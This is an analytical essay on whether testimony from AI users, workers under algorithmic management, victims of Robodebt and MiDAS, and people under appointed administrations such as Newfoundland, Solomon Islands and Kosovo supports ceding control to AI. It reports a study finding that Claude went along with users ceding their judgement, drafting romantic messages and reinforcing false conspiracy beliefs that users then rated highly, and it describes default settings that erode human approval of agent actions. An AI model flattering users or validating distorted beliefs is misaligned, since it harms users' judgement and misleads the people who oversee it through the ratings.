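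If users had been approving actions by reflex, removing the approval step would reduce safety only slightly, and Anthropic says that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Users can switch approvals back on, but a new customer who never opens the settings now gives up step-by-step approval without deciding to. This is a small, reversible example of how people could lose a veto gradually, first by not using it and then because a default changes.

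### When people hand over personal decisions

Software is a good place to study delegation because the results are easy to check. Personal decisions are closer to what Paul means by a transformative choice, since they involve a person's values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that conversations with Claude were undermining people's judgement. Their main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

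On this definition, a person is disempowered if a conversation leaves her with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really her own, or acting against her values. Deferring to an AI isn't enough by itself, and neither is losing a skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered, but an endoscopist who stops noticing adenomas might be, because her beliefs about the patient have become less accurate.

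The researchers couldn't see what people valued or what they did after a conversation, so they mostly measured whether the conversation had the potential to disempower someone. They had a Claude model rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, though that is not a demanding test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, by Anthropic's estimate. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. Some users asked Claude what to send a romantic interest, and it wrote complete messages, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Others asked it to judge whether a partner was manipulative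 and accepted its answer. Users generally asked for this kind of help and seldom pushed back. Anthropic says the problem came "from people voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude went along with it.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had actually made a value judgement or acted in a way that wasn't true to themselves. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote back that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition.

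The researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret, as they acknowledge when explaining the low ratings. Someone who sent a message Claude had written and was delighted by the warm reply would usually not have been counted. The data therefore show that some people regret following an AI's advice, but not what share of those who follow it do.

The records also don't show how many people had regrets they never typed. In the December sample, the researchers found signs of an action that went against the user's values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of 1.5 million. They could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it, so the true number is probably higher.

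The most troubling result for anyone relying on testimony concerns people who had come to believe something false. Some became convinced that they were the target of a conspiracy, and ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most kept believing it, and conversations like theirs got better ratings than average. Their approval isn't independent evidence that the advice was good, because the advice had changed what they believed. The testimony of the vampire's friends is unreliable for a similar reason, except that the bite changed their preferences.

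Over the year, a growing share of rated conversations had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models may also have given people less reason to complain about simple failures, leaving conversations about personal problems as a larger share of the sample.

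### A company studying its own product

Much of the evidence on how people use AI comes from the companies that sell it. Sharma and McCain did their study at Anthropic and used Claude to classify conversations with Claude. Their findings on regret and false beliefs don't make the company look good, which is some reason to trust them. The study of Claude Code seems more favorable to a business that wants customers to let its agents run longer.

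Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic has given some research partners access to data under agreements that let them choose their own questions and publish inconvenient findings. It kept the right to review their work, including for confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic gave METR more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, though other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

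A society deciding whether to give AI systems more authority would face a worse version of this problem if the companies supplying those systems owned the main records of how people had fared.

### How far these witnesses help

Heavy users differ from other people in ways that probably affect how much they like delegating. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) draws on surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of self-driving cars, autonomous surgery and automated cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. People who used ride-sharing apps, and so already let someone else drive, were also more supportive of self-driving cars. But people were less supportive of automating tasks they were used to doing themselves.

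These surveys predate modern chatbots and can't show whether familiarity with the technology makes people more favourable or favourable people seek it out. Either way, the people most comfortable with delegating were likely to be among the first to use AI agents. Their satisfaction is weak evidence about people who prefer to do things themselves, who would also have to live under AI authority if their society chose it.

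Heavy users can also quit. A developer who has a bad week with Claude can switch to a competitor's model or write the code herself, so her good experience comes partly from Anthropic's need to keep her as a customer. Human law also protects her. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the customer can sue a company run by people, and a human judge will hear the case. Ceding control would remove these protections, so praise from people who have them is weak evidence of what life would be like afterward.

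Their reports of dependence are more relevant to the decision to cede control. Developers became reluctant to work without AI even though they could stop using it whenever they liked and METR offered to pay them. Going back would presumably be harder for a society whose administration had run on AI for twenty years, especially if the officials who once did the work had retired. The comparison is imperfect because a developer is only choosing what is convenient for her, while a government could deliberately keep trained people in reserve, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. But a government would have to plan for this early, since the colonoscopy study suggests that experienced people might lose some of their skill within months without noticing.

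Users know better than anyone else whether AI has brought them relief. Developers who no longer have to do tedious work can say how much better their days are, even if they misjudge how much time they save. Their reports don't tell us whether people would be relieved to stop making collective decisions, which few of them spend their days on. The nearest cases may be the roughly 1 in 2,500 conversations in which users seemed unable to get through the day without Claude. Some asked it whether to shower or eat first. But many of these people were already in difficulty, and about a quarter of those with moderate or severe dependence had nobody else to turn to. They may have asked Claude to decide because they were struggling, so their cases can't show that delegating made them less able to cope.

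A user's report also can't cover how her delegation affected other people. The person who received a love letter scripted by Claude couldn't rate Claude's response thumbs up or thumbs down, and a patient whose adenoma went unnoticed may not find out for years.

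## What people subject to automated decisions report

The users in the previous section mostly chose to use AI in their work and lives. Warehouse workers who get their shifts from an app usually had no such choice, and neither did benefit claimants who got letters saying they owed the government thousands of dollars. Researchers have surveyed these workers, and public inquiries have heard from the claimants.

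### Workers with software for a manager

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning work, setting its pace or rating workers. On a typical ride-hailing app, the software offers a driver a trip and gives her a few seconds to accept it. Passengers rate her, and if her average falls too low, the company may close her account, which amounts to firing her.

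Ordinary employers have adopted parts of this system. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents a survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. Interviewers phoned a random sample of mobile numbers in late 2024 and early 2025, so the results depend less on enthusiasts volunteering than most research on AI users does. Software set the working hours of 24% of workers and assigned tasks to 21%. It ranked 12% against their colleagues, and 7% said it could cancel their shifts if their rating fell.

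On average, workers managed by software were only slightly worse off than others. The survey measured autonomy by asking how much say people had over the order, method and speed of their tasks. Autonomy had a correlation of about −0.04 with algorithmic management, so whether software managed someone explained less than 1% of the differences in autonomy between workers. Algorithmic management was even more weakly correlated with stress.

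The differences were larger for the roughly 2% of workers who faced every type of digital monitoring and algorithmic management the researchers identified. Their autonomy was about 0.3 standard deviations below average, and they reported the most stress of any group. But workers who used no digital tools had just as little autonomy and reported the least stress. Some of the most closely managed workers may therefore have had little autonomy even before they were managed this way.

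None of this shows that the software caused the stress, since a lorry driver, for example, may be stressed because she works nights. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the same survey to compare particular practices. Workers had the least discretion where software controlled how they did their tasks and how fast, and the harms seemed to add up when several practices applied to the same person. The results also varied a great deal between countries, possibly because some workers have a way to object. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite research showing that works councils, which represent employees in German companies, have limited what employers can do with such software.

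The 17 working conditions compared in the survey report don't include whether workers thought the software's decisions were fair. A Finnish survey comes a little closer to measuring this. FEPS, a European think tank, reports that fewer than half of the respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about these systems or felt they could influence how it used the systems.

Managers give more favorable reports in surveys. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, which reports on the same survey, managers often thought the tools improved their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying, though some worried about unclear accountability and workers' health. Like the delighted hiring manager in the first section, they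 are mostly describing software that manages other people.

### Drivers who like the app

People who work through online platforms are under much closer control than most employees. In a European survey of people who provide professional services remotely through platforms, three-quarters said the platform tracked their time constantly and half said it watched their screens, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026). The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook 2021*, based on surveys and interviews with about 12,000 workers, found that drivers and couriers who turn down a job may damage their rating or lose later work.

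*The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), Lindsey Cameron's seven-year study of ride-hailing drivers, found that many enjoyed working under an algorithm and felt they had real choices. The app divides the work into a long series of small decisions, such as whether to accept a trip or drive to a particular neighbourhood. Some drivers followed its suggestions and others tried to game it, but both groups came to see themselves as skilled.

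Cameron thinks this sense of choice can hide what is wrong with the job. That may be so, but a driver who prefers an app to a supervisor who shouts at her isn't necessarily confused, and dismissing her report would repeat the mistake Khader warns about. The drivers' contentment is better evidence about small choices than about large ones. A driver decides which trips to take, but she can do little except leave if she objects to the share of the fare the company gives her.

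### Robodebt

Benefit claimants can't quit as easily as drivers can. Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare, some several years old. A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a total for a longer period, often a year. The scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated the result as her actual income. It then billed her unless she could prove otherwise, often by finding old payslips.

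Suppose, with invented figures, that a student earns $13,000 in half a year of full-time work. She then goes back to her course, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights, and correctly claims benefits. Averaging gives her an income of $500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the software will conclude that each payment was $175 too high:

13 × 0.5 × (500 − 150) = 2,275

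She owes nothing, but she gets a bill for $2,275. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes steady earnings all year. That is a poor assumption for people without regular full-time hours, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year don't match.

The robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, but the government has spoken of more than half a million victims. There is no simple error rate, because some people probably had been overpaid. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

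In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), former nurse Felicity de Somerville says the benefits agency took $11,500 from her bank account without warning just after her maternity leave ended, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She could not then pay for medical care for her ill daughter, but she still counts herself lucky compared with others. Another recipient described spending hours on the phone to the agency and said "No one would listen," according to The Canberra Times. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

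Some people challenged their debts under Robodebt and won. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against income averaging, and several oversight agencies looked into the scheme. But each tribunal ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the software kept producing new ones. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, dates the pilot to April 2015 and the end of debts based on averaging alone to November 2019, more than four and a half years later.

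Some of the delay was deliberate. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), found that two officials had intentionally misled others, one misleading another department while it was preparing a cabinet submission in 2015 and the other misleading the national ombudsman. The scheme stopped relying on averaging around the time a court case forced a decision on the practice. In the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, ministers quoted the inquiry's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

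### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went further than Robodebt by accusing people of fraud. The state's unemployment agency began using it in October 2013 to look for discrepancies in claimants' records and decide whether the claimants had cheated. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data-import fault that often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed. Claimants who sued also alleged that it spread their wages evenly over the weeks, as Robodebt did, and that it treated not answering its questionnaire as proof of fraud.

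MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The computer alone had decided about 22,000 of the cases that the state later reviewed, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that 93% of those findings were wrong.

The state then turned to about 28,000 other fraud findings from the same years. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that, by May 2017, it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. The computer hadn't decided these cases alone, so human involvement may have prevented many errors, though the cases may also have differed to begin with. But nearly half of the reviewed findings were still wrong, so an official's involvement would have given someone accused of fraud little reason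 to feel safe.

Michigan law allowed a penalty of 400% on top of repayment, so a claimant whom the agency accused of wrongly collecting $1,000 could owe $5,000. In Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016), Michigan resident Theresa Martin describes opening a bill for almost $9,000 with no idea what it was for. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to notify accused claimants properly in 2014, which kept many of them from appealing in time.

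MiDAS made these decisions for nearly two years. By August 2017, the state had reversed 70% of the fraud findings and repaid $20.8 million, according to Deadline Detroit. The repayments did not compensate people for what had happened to them in the meantime. A lawsuit that claimants filed in 2015 was not settled until 2022, for $20 million.

### The Dutch benefits affair, and a service people liked

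In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare allowances. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model used foreign nationality as a risk factor and that officials got no information on why a score was high. The authority could demand the whole allowance back over a missing signature, and some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct in 2017, but the government didn't resign over the affair until January 2021.

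A model that learns from data is closer to modern AI than income averaging is, but this one only chose whom to investigate. Officials and judges had read the law as requiring full repayment, and parents would have suffered from that reading even if a clerk had picked their files at random.

Some automated services get good ratings from their users. In 2024, the US Internal Revenue Service tested Direct File, a free website that asked people about their income and worked out their tax. More than 140,000 taxpayers used it, and 90% of those who answered a survey rated it excellent or above average. Users had volunteered and had fairly simple taxes, so other taxpayers might have rated it lower.

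Direct File and Robodebt both used rules and records to calculate what a person owed the state. Direct File users could correct a wrong figure before it had any effect on them, while Robodebt recipients often had to correct it after the bill had arrived, using documents they might no longer have. This may be the main reason the two groups' reports differ.

### People who only imagine AI rule

Pollsters have asked people who have never lived under AI authority whether they would want to. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs the Global Dialogues surveys, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. An earlier round found nearly 38%, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

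Readers can easily mistake these answers for evidence that AI rule would go well. Someone who says AI would govern better is predicting the result of something she hasn't tried, and other people's testimony was supposed to improve on that kind of guess. Her answer also depends on what she thinks of politicians. If she believes her representatives take bribes, she can agree with the statement while knowing nothing about AI.

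The figure also varies. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions than *local* elected representatives. The wording may explain some of the difference, or the project may have surveyed a different mix of people.

Most people who think AI could decide better than humans don't seem to want it to. In the survey of 1,103 people, 3.7% said the best way to handle community decisions was for an AI to decide on their behalf, and 8.4% chose having a human do so. Another 49.7% wanted an AI to help them understand the issues and leave the decision to them. Even when asked to assume that AI would decide more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

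Many people seem to care about having a say whether or not it leads to better decisions, and testimony about results wouldn't capture this. But the respondents don't represent the world's population. The project recruited them online, and 67% were under 35.

Willingness matters for whether a government has people's consent. A patient's consent gives a surgeon permission to operate, but she can't learn from it how patients feel a year later. Someone deciding whether to cede control needs to know both whether people consent and how people feel after living with automated decisions, and these polls cover only the first.

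### Who the inquiries heard

People whose benefits arrive on time have no reason to contact an inquiry. The Australian royal commission heard from 115 witnesses, including officials, and received 1,099 submissions, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Even if every submission had come from a different recipient, only about one in 400 people with a debt would have made one. Per Capita (2023), an Australian think tank, analysed recipients' statements and found extremely negative reactions to every part of the process. Furious people were probably more likely to make a statement, so the analysis doesn't show how the typical recipient felt.

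Michigan's records allow a partial check on whether the people who complained were unusual. Only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. A later review of cases that the MiDAS computer system had decided alone, which didn't depend on anyone appealing, found almost the same error rate. The people who appealed therefore don't seem to have been more likely to be innocent than others the system accused.

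Their experience also differs from that of the European workers because inquiries are held to investigate disasters, while a random survey mostly reaches people whose week has been ordinary. As in Pettigrew's adoption example, very bad outcomes for a minority can outweigh the satisfaction of the majority. A survey in which most people were content therefore wouldn't be enough to recommend giving AI authority, particularly if the people it harmed could not appeal.

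### Crude software and human authority

The harshest testimony concerns software that was much cruder than current AI. Robodebt's central error was a simple division of annual income into equal fortnightly amounts. A capable AI system could ask a student when she had worked, read her payslips and notice that her earnings stopped in July. It would probably make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so MiDAS's 93% error rate is no guide to how often it would be wrong.

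But better software could make the remaining mistakes harder to prove. Whiteford could explain in a few sentences what was wrong with income averaging, and anyone who had worked irregular hours could see that he was right. The Dutch officials couldn't see why a parent had a high score, and the parent was even less able to dispute it. If an AI system is usually right, officials also have more reason to disbelieve someone who says it made a mistake about her.

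The other difference is that humans were in charge throughout. Officials chose income averaging and kept using it after tribunals had ruled against it, and two of them misled people whose job was to check. Someone who favours AI rule could fairly call this testimony against human government. An AI system with no career to protect might have dropped the method after the first ruling. That would depend on what the system was trying to achieve, which we can't learn from claimants' experience of Robodebt.

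They relied heavily on institutions outside the agency that had wronged them. The royal commission began only after Australians had elected a new government. In Michigan, the lawyer Steve Gray helped expose the false accusations while advocating for claimants. Bridge Michigan reports that a new governor put him in charge of the unemployment agency in 2019. If people had ceded control of the agency, the courts and the governor's office to AI, they could not have made such an appointment, however many of them wanted to.

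## Places run by appointed or foreign administrators: what the governed said

Australians eventually voted out the government that had defended robodebt. Other populations have lived for years under administrators they could not vote out, and a few were later asked, in a referendum or a survey, whether they wanted more of this kind of rule. These administrators were all human, but in most of these places one unelected body made nearly all the decisions that bound people. That makes their experience closer to living under AI authority than a dispute with a single benefits agency is.

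### How Newfoundland gave up its parliament

Newfoundland is the most informative case, because its people governed themselves, then lived under appointed officials for fifteen years, and then voted on what should come next. In the early 1930s it was a self-governing British dominion, like Canada. It depended heavily on exporting salted fish, and the Great Depression wrecked that trade. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Impacts of the Collapse of Responsible Government* describes riots outside the legislature in 1932, after the finance minister accused the prime minister of misusing public money. By the end of that year the country seemed likely to miss interest payments on its $100 million public debt.

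Britain agreed to help in return for more control. It sent the Newfoundland Royal Commission, led by Lord Amulree, which took evidence in private so that witnesses could speak freely. The commission's *Amulree Report* (1933) called default "a suicidal policy" if any other course was open. It recommended that Britain take responsibility for Newfoundland's finances and that Newfoundlanders give up elected government for a time, to have "a rest from politics". The report blamed the crisis on corruption and mismanagement, and Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador faults it for ignoring the Depression.

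The legislature accepted the plan. Long notes in a study of the handover that Amulree's scheme made no provision for a popular vote. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, the British had already decided, without telling Prime Minister Frederick Alderdice, to rule out default and edge Newfoundland into accepting an appointed government. So Newfoundland's representatives did consent, but they were facing bankruptcy and the British had already chosen the outcome.

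The Commission of Government took office in February 1934. It consisted of a governor and six commissioners, three from Britain and three from Newfoundland, and London chose all of them. In *P.A. Clutterbuck on Morley Richards and the Record of the Commission*, an introduction to documents from the period, the historian Peter Neary writes that the commission both made the laws and carried them out, and that the British commissioners ran finance and the economy. The commission answered to the parliament in London, where Newfoundlanders had no vote.

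Newfoundland was supposed to regain self-government once it was self-supporting and its people asked for it. But Neary (1983) points out in *Newfoundland's Union with Canada, 1949* that nobody defined "self-supporting" or laid down how the people were to ask. He considers these omissions critical because they left the British a great deal of room to manoeuvre later.

### Fourteen years without a national election

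Many people welcomed the change. A newspaper editorial in December 1933 reported that the most common feeling, "especially among diligent and hard-working citizens", was thankfulness for a break from party politics. By the end of 1935 this goodwill had largely worn off. Unemployment remained high, protesters had gathered to demand work or food, and the commissioners met in relative secrecy. More people were living on government relief in 1939 than when the Commission took over. A reporter for London's *Daily Express* who arrived that January judged the Commission "overwhelmingly unpopular".

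Then the Second World War brought Canadian and American military bases. In the summer of 1942 about 20,000 Newfoundlanders were working on defence construction, and the once bankrupt country was making interest-free loans to Britain. According to Neary, the political order faced no real threat during the war. The form of government did not change between 1939 and 1942, so the change in mood probably owed more to wages than to the quality of the administration. Surveying Newfoundlanders in only one of those years would have led to the wrong conclusion about appointed rule in general.

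Clement Attlee, the British minister responsible for the dominions, visited Newfoundland in 1942 and found that the Commission had done nothing to prepare for a return to self-government. He compared the typical Newfoundlander to a man who had sworn off alcohol after a spell of drunkenness and now wanted to drink in moderation, but didn't quite trust himself. Attlee may have read the mood correctly, but he was describing people his own government ruled, and they had no elections in which to correct him.

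By 1945 Newfoundland was supporting itself, so it had met one of the two conditions for getting its parliament back. Britain still decided what would happen next. In 1944 the Dominions Office, which dealt with Newfoundland, had favoured paying for about ten years of development there, with a joint board supervising the spending. Commissioners who heard of the plan warned that announcing it before a vote would guarantee an overwhelming majority for self-government. The Treasury refused to pay, and British officials began encouraging union with Canada instead.

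That warning affects how much the later vote can count as testimony. If the commissioners were right, the same people, with the same memories of both systems, would have voted differently had London offered more money.

### The ballot of 1948

In 1946 Newfoundlanders elected a National Convention to recommend forms of government for a referendum ballot. Its members recommended responsible government (a cabinet answerable to an elected legislature, as before 1934) and continued rule by the Commission. They voted 29 to 16 against adding union with Canada. The British government added it anyway, arguing in an official despatch reproduced in Hansard (1948) that it would be wrong to deprive people of the chance to consider union. It also limited any further Commission rule to five years, after which there would be another test of public opinion.

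Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums* reports that no option won a majority in June, so the least popular one was dropped and people voted again in July.

| Option | 3 June 1948 | 22 July 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible government, as in 1933 | 69,400 (44.6%) | 71,334 (47.7%) |
| Confederation with Canada | 64,066 (41.1%) | 78,323 (52.3%) |
| Commission of Government for five more years | 22,311 (14.3%) | Not on the ballot |

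Six out of seven voters in June chose to end appointed rule, though they could have kept it for a limited period. Union with Canada also meant an elected government, because Newfoundland would become a province with its own legislature. The two leading options were therefore different kinds of democracy.

The Commission won 14.3% of the vote although nobody had campaigned for it, and FitzGerald (1992), in *The Confederation of Newfoundland with Canada, 1946-1949*, thinks it did extremely well in the circumstances. It won 42% in the northern district of Twillingate, just behind Canada, but only 8% on the Avalon Peninsula, which includes the capital, St. John's, compared with 20% elsewhere. FitzGerald mentions that some of its supporters were civil servants and their families, who feared they would lose government jobs if the government changed. He also finds that some people in Fogo voted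 to join Canada because the Commission had never built the hospital it promised them.

The July figures hint at what the Commission's supporters wanted next. Total votes fell by 6,120 from June, while Canada gained 14,257 and responsible government gained 1,934. If everyone who backed either of those options in June backed it again in July, and nobody new voted, then Commission supporters who voted again preferred Canada by about seven to one. Some of those June voters must have switched or stayed at home, but the pattern suggests that people who were content with appointed rule were not keen to restore the old parliament.

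### Who was voting

Newfoundland's electorate included two of the kinds of witness described in the first section. Older people had voted before 1934 and could compare the two systems. But almost half of eligible voters in 1946 had been too young to vote at the last election, fourteen years earlier, and had spent their adult lives under the Commission or a government they had no part in choosing. The ballots were secret, so nobody knows how far the two groups disagreed.

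Albert Perlin, a journalist who opposed union with Canada, worried that years without politics had changed people's preferences. He wrote in May 1946 that "our political senses have been dulled", and that wartime prosperity had made matters worse. Low turnout in that year's election for the convention seemed to support his view. But people then followed the convention's debates on the radio, and 88% of eligible voters took part in the first referendum. Their interest in politics returned once their votes would decide something, even after fourteen years without a national election.

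That is mildly reassuring about long periods of delegation. But the Commission never tried to persuade Newfoundlanders that elections were a bad idea, and Newfoundlanders could hear about other countries' elections throughout. Fourteen years is also much shorter than the forty that shaped East Germans' views of the state.

### Conspiracy or choice

Historians disagree about how freely Newfoundlanders chose Canada. Blake (2018) argues in *Newfoundland's 1948 Referendum* that they knew what they were voting for. He says the deciding factor was "social citizenship", the promise of family allowances, pensions and public services that people elsewhere already had. Opponents called the family allowance a bribe, but Blake thinks poor families who voted for a more secure life were making a sensible, self-interested choice.

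FitzGerald considers the July campaign mainly sectarian and personal. The Catholic archbishop opposed union with Canada, and supporters of union used this to rally Protestants, with help from the Orange Order, a Protestant fraternal society. Joseph Smallwood led the campaign for union. A diarist in the Labrador settlement of Nutak recorded that someone at a nearby mission had told one resident that "God and Mr. Smallwood" expected him to vote for it. A couple in Nutak had grown to love Smallwood from his broadcasts but mistakenly thought he stood for responsible government, so they cast the only two votes it received there.

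One confused couple doesn't refute Blake's claim about the electorate, which rests on much broader evidence, such as police reports of keen interest in the convention's debates. But voters can be interested in a debate without understanding it, and FitzGerald's examples show that a vote share can include people who meant the opposite.

A more serious charge is that Britain and Canada arranged the result. The two governments had agreed by late 1945 that union was Newfoundland's "natural destiny", and they kept their cooperation quiet. The writer and entertainer Greg Malone treats this as a hidden plot in his book *Don't Tell the Newfoundlanders*. Webb (2013), reviewing the book in *Confederation as Conspiracy*, accepts that both governments worked behind the scenes to encourage voters to join Canada, but says that historians had known the facts for years. Neary judges that "to influence is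 not to engineer". British officials were unsure how the vote would go and had plans ready to restore self-government if voters rejected union.

Neary and FitzGerald also disagree about whether the vote was clean. Neary found no evidence to support rumours of irregularities, while FitzGerald, writing nine years later, concludes that there were some. About 3,500 people switching sides would have reversed the July result, so even modest cheating could have changed the outcome.

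Little of this affects what the referendums show about appointed rule. The alleged plot concerned the choice between Canada and independence, and no plausible amount of fraud would turn the Commission's 14% into a majority. The harder problem is that voters were choosing a future government and had no reason to rate the Commission's past performance. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Why did Confederation Win?* suggests that many people associated responsible government with poverty and scandal. A voter could think the commissioners had governed well and still vote to join Canada for the pension, or think they had governed badly and still support them because the old politicians had been worse.

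### Solomon Islands

The people of Solomon Islands, a country in the South Pacific, judged outsiders far more favourably. By 2003, armed groups had brought five years of violence and extortion, and the government could no longer control them. It asked its neighbours for help, and parliament passed a law giving foreign police and officials their powers. The Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI) arrived in July 2003. Australia led it and provided most of the money, and other Pacific countries contributed staff.

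RAMSI had much less authority than Newfoundland's commissioners. Its police made arrests and its officials worked inside ministries, but Solomon Islanders still elected a parliament, and their government could have asked the mission to leave. RAMSI gradually reduced its role and left in 2017.

People approved of the mission before they had any experience of it. *People Speak To RAMSI!* (Roughan, 2004) reports that a local development organisation questioned 2,100 people shortly before the first troops landed, and 94% approved of the intervention. From 2006, the Australian National University ran a regular People's Survey on RAMSI's behalf. The 2007 survey covered more than 5,000 people, and New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, reported that 90% wanted RAMSI to stay (RNZ, 2007). RNZ reported 84% support in a later survey (RNZ, 2011). In 2013, 86% supported RAMSI's presence and 8% did not,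 according to an official answer to Australia's Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs.

For 2008, RNZ's *RAMSI support drops slightly in yearly survey* (2008) put support for RAMSI at 86%, but Scoop's *Listening to Hearts And Minds of Solomon Islanders* gave 89%. The higher figure fits better with RNZ's description of the 88% in 2009 as "another drop". Either way, support stayed between 84% and 90% from 2007 to 2013.

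### Would people have told the interviewers otherwise?

RAMSI paid for a survey about itself, and an Australian university ran it. An obvious suspicion is that people gave answers to please the interviewer, which survey researchers call courtesy bias. Manasseh Sogavare, the prime minister in 2007, said the results lacked credibility, though he was often in conflict with the mission and had his own reasons to want lower numbers. A RAMSI official replied that the interviewers had spoken to ordinary people and not just to important men in the capital. That reply addresses who took part, but not whether they were being polite.

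Several details suggest that courtesy wasn't the main explanation. The interviewers were trained Solomon Islanders, so respondents weren't facing a foreign official. The 94% approval rate came from a local organisation when there was no mission to please. Respondents also felt free to criticise, and in 2013 many were dissatisfied with the police, whom RAMSI had spent a decade rebuilding. On the island of Malaita, support fell from 87% to 76% in a single year, which is hard to explain by courtesy alone. *Perception of Peacekeeping in Solomon Islands Post RAMSI* (2019), which used a survey taken after the mission had left, found that people still thought well of its contribution even though they had less reason to flatter it.

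The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. In a separate survey in July 2005, published by Scoop, interviewers told people that "Some leaders want RAMSI to leave Solomon Islands quickly" and asked whether it should. Respondents had to disagree in order to support the mission, which guards against the habit of agreeing with interviewers. But someone who wanted RAMSI out within five years would also have disagreed, because of the word "quickly". The opening words also made the question a choice between RAMSI and politicians, many of whom respondents distrusted.

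People could also have supported the mission's presence out of fear that violence would return, without thinking that it governed well. Solomon Times reported that 74% of those interviewed in 2008 thought violence would or might return if RAMSI left soon. Five years after the troops landed, most people still didn't trust their own institutions to keep the peace, which could count for or against RAMSI.

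The Solomon Islanders surveyed also weren't paying for RAMSI, on which Australia spent about A$2.6 billion in its first ten years. The Lowy Institute's *Australia's costly investment in Solomon Islands* credits the mission with restoring order quickly and helping a shattered economy recover, but asks whether these achievements were worth the price, which a survey of the people who received the help couldn't determine.

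### Kosovo

The United Nations governed Kosovo after a NATO bombing campaign forced Serbian troops out in 1999. Nobody in Kosovo voted on the arrangement, although most of the Albanian majority welcomed the end of Serbian control. The UN's chief representative could make laws, overrule administrative decisions by courts and ministers, and dismiss officials. Kosovo elected an assembly in 2001, but the representative kept the final say. Kosovo's ombudsman criticised UN staff's immunity from the local courts.

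The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) regularly polled people on how satisfied they were with the mission. A clear majority said they were satisfied in late 2002, but within about two years only a minority did. UNDP and the mission were both part of the UN, so courtesy might have inflated these figures, as it might have when RAMSI's own surveyors asked about RAMSI. Any inflation was too small to hide the fall in satisfaction.

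Satisfaction fell partly because jobs were scarce, the electricity supply was unreliable, and rioting in March 2004 killed 19 people. But most Albanians also wanted independence, and the UN had put off deciding on it. Kosovo Serbs had different complaints, chiefly about their safety, and generally opposed independence. A single satisfaction figure combines all these reasons, so we can't tell from it whether a dissatisfied Albanian thought the UN ran the power stations badly or thought it shouldn't have been running them at all.

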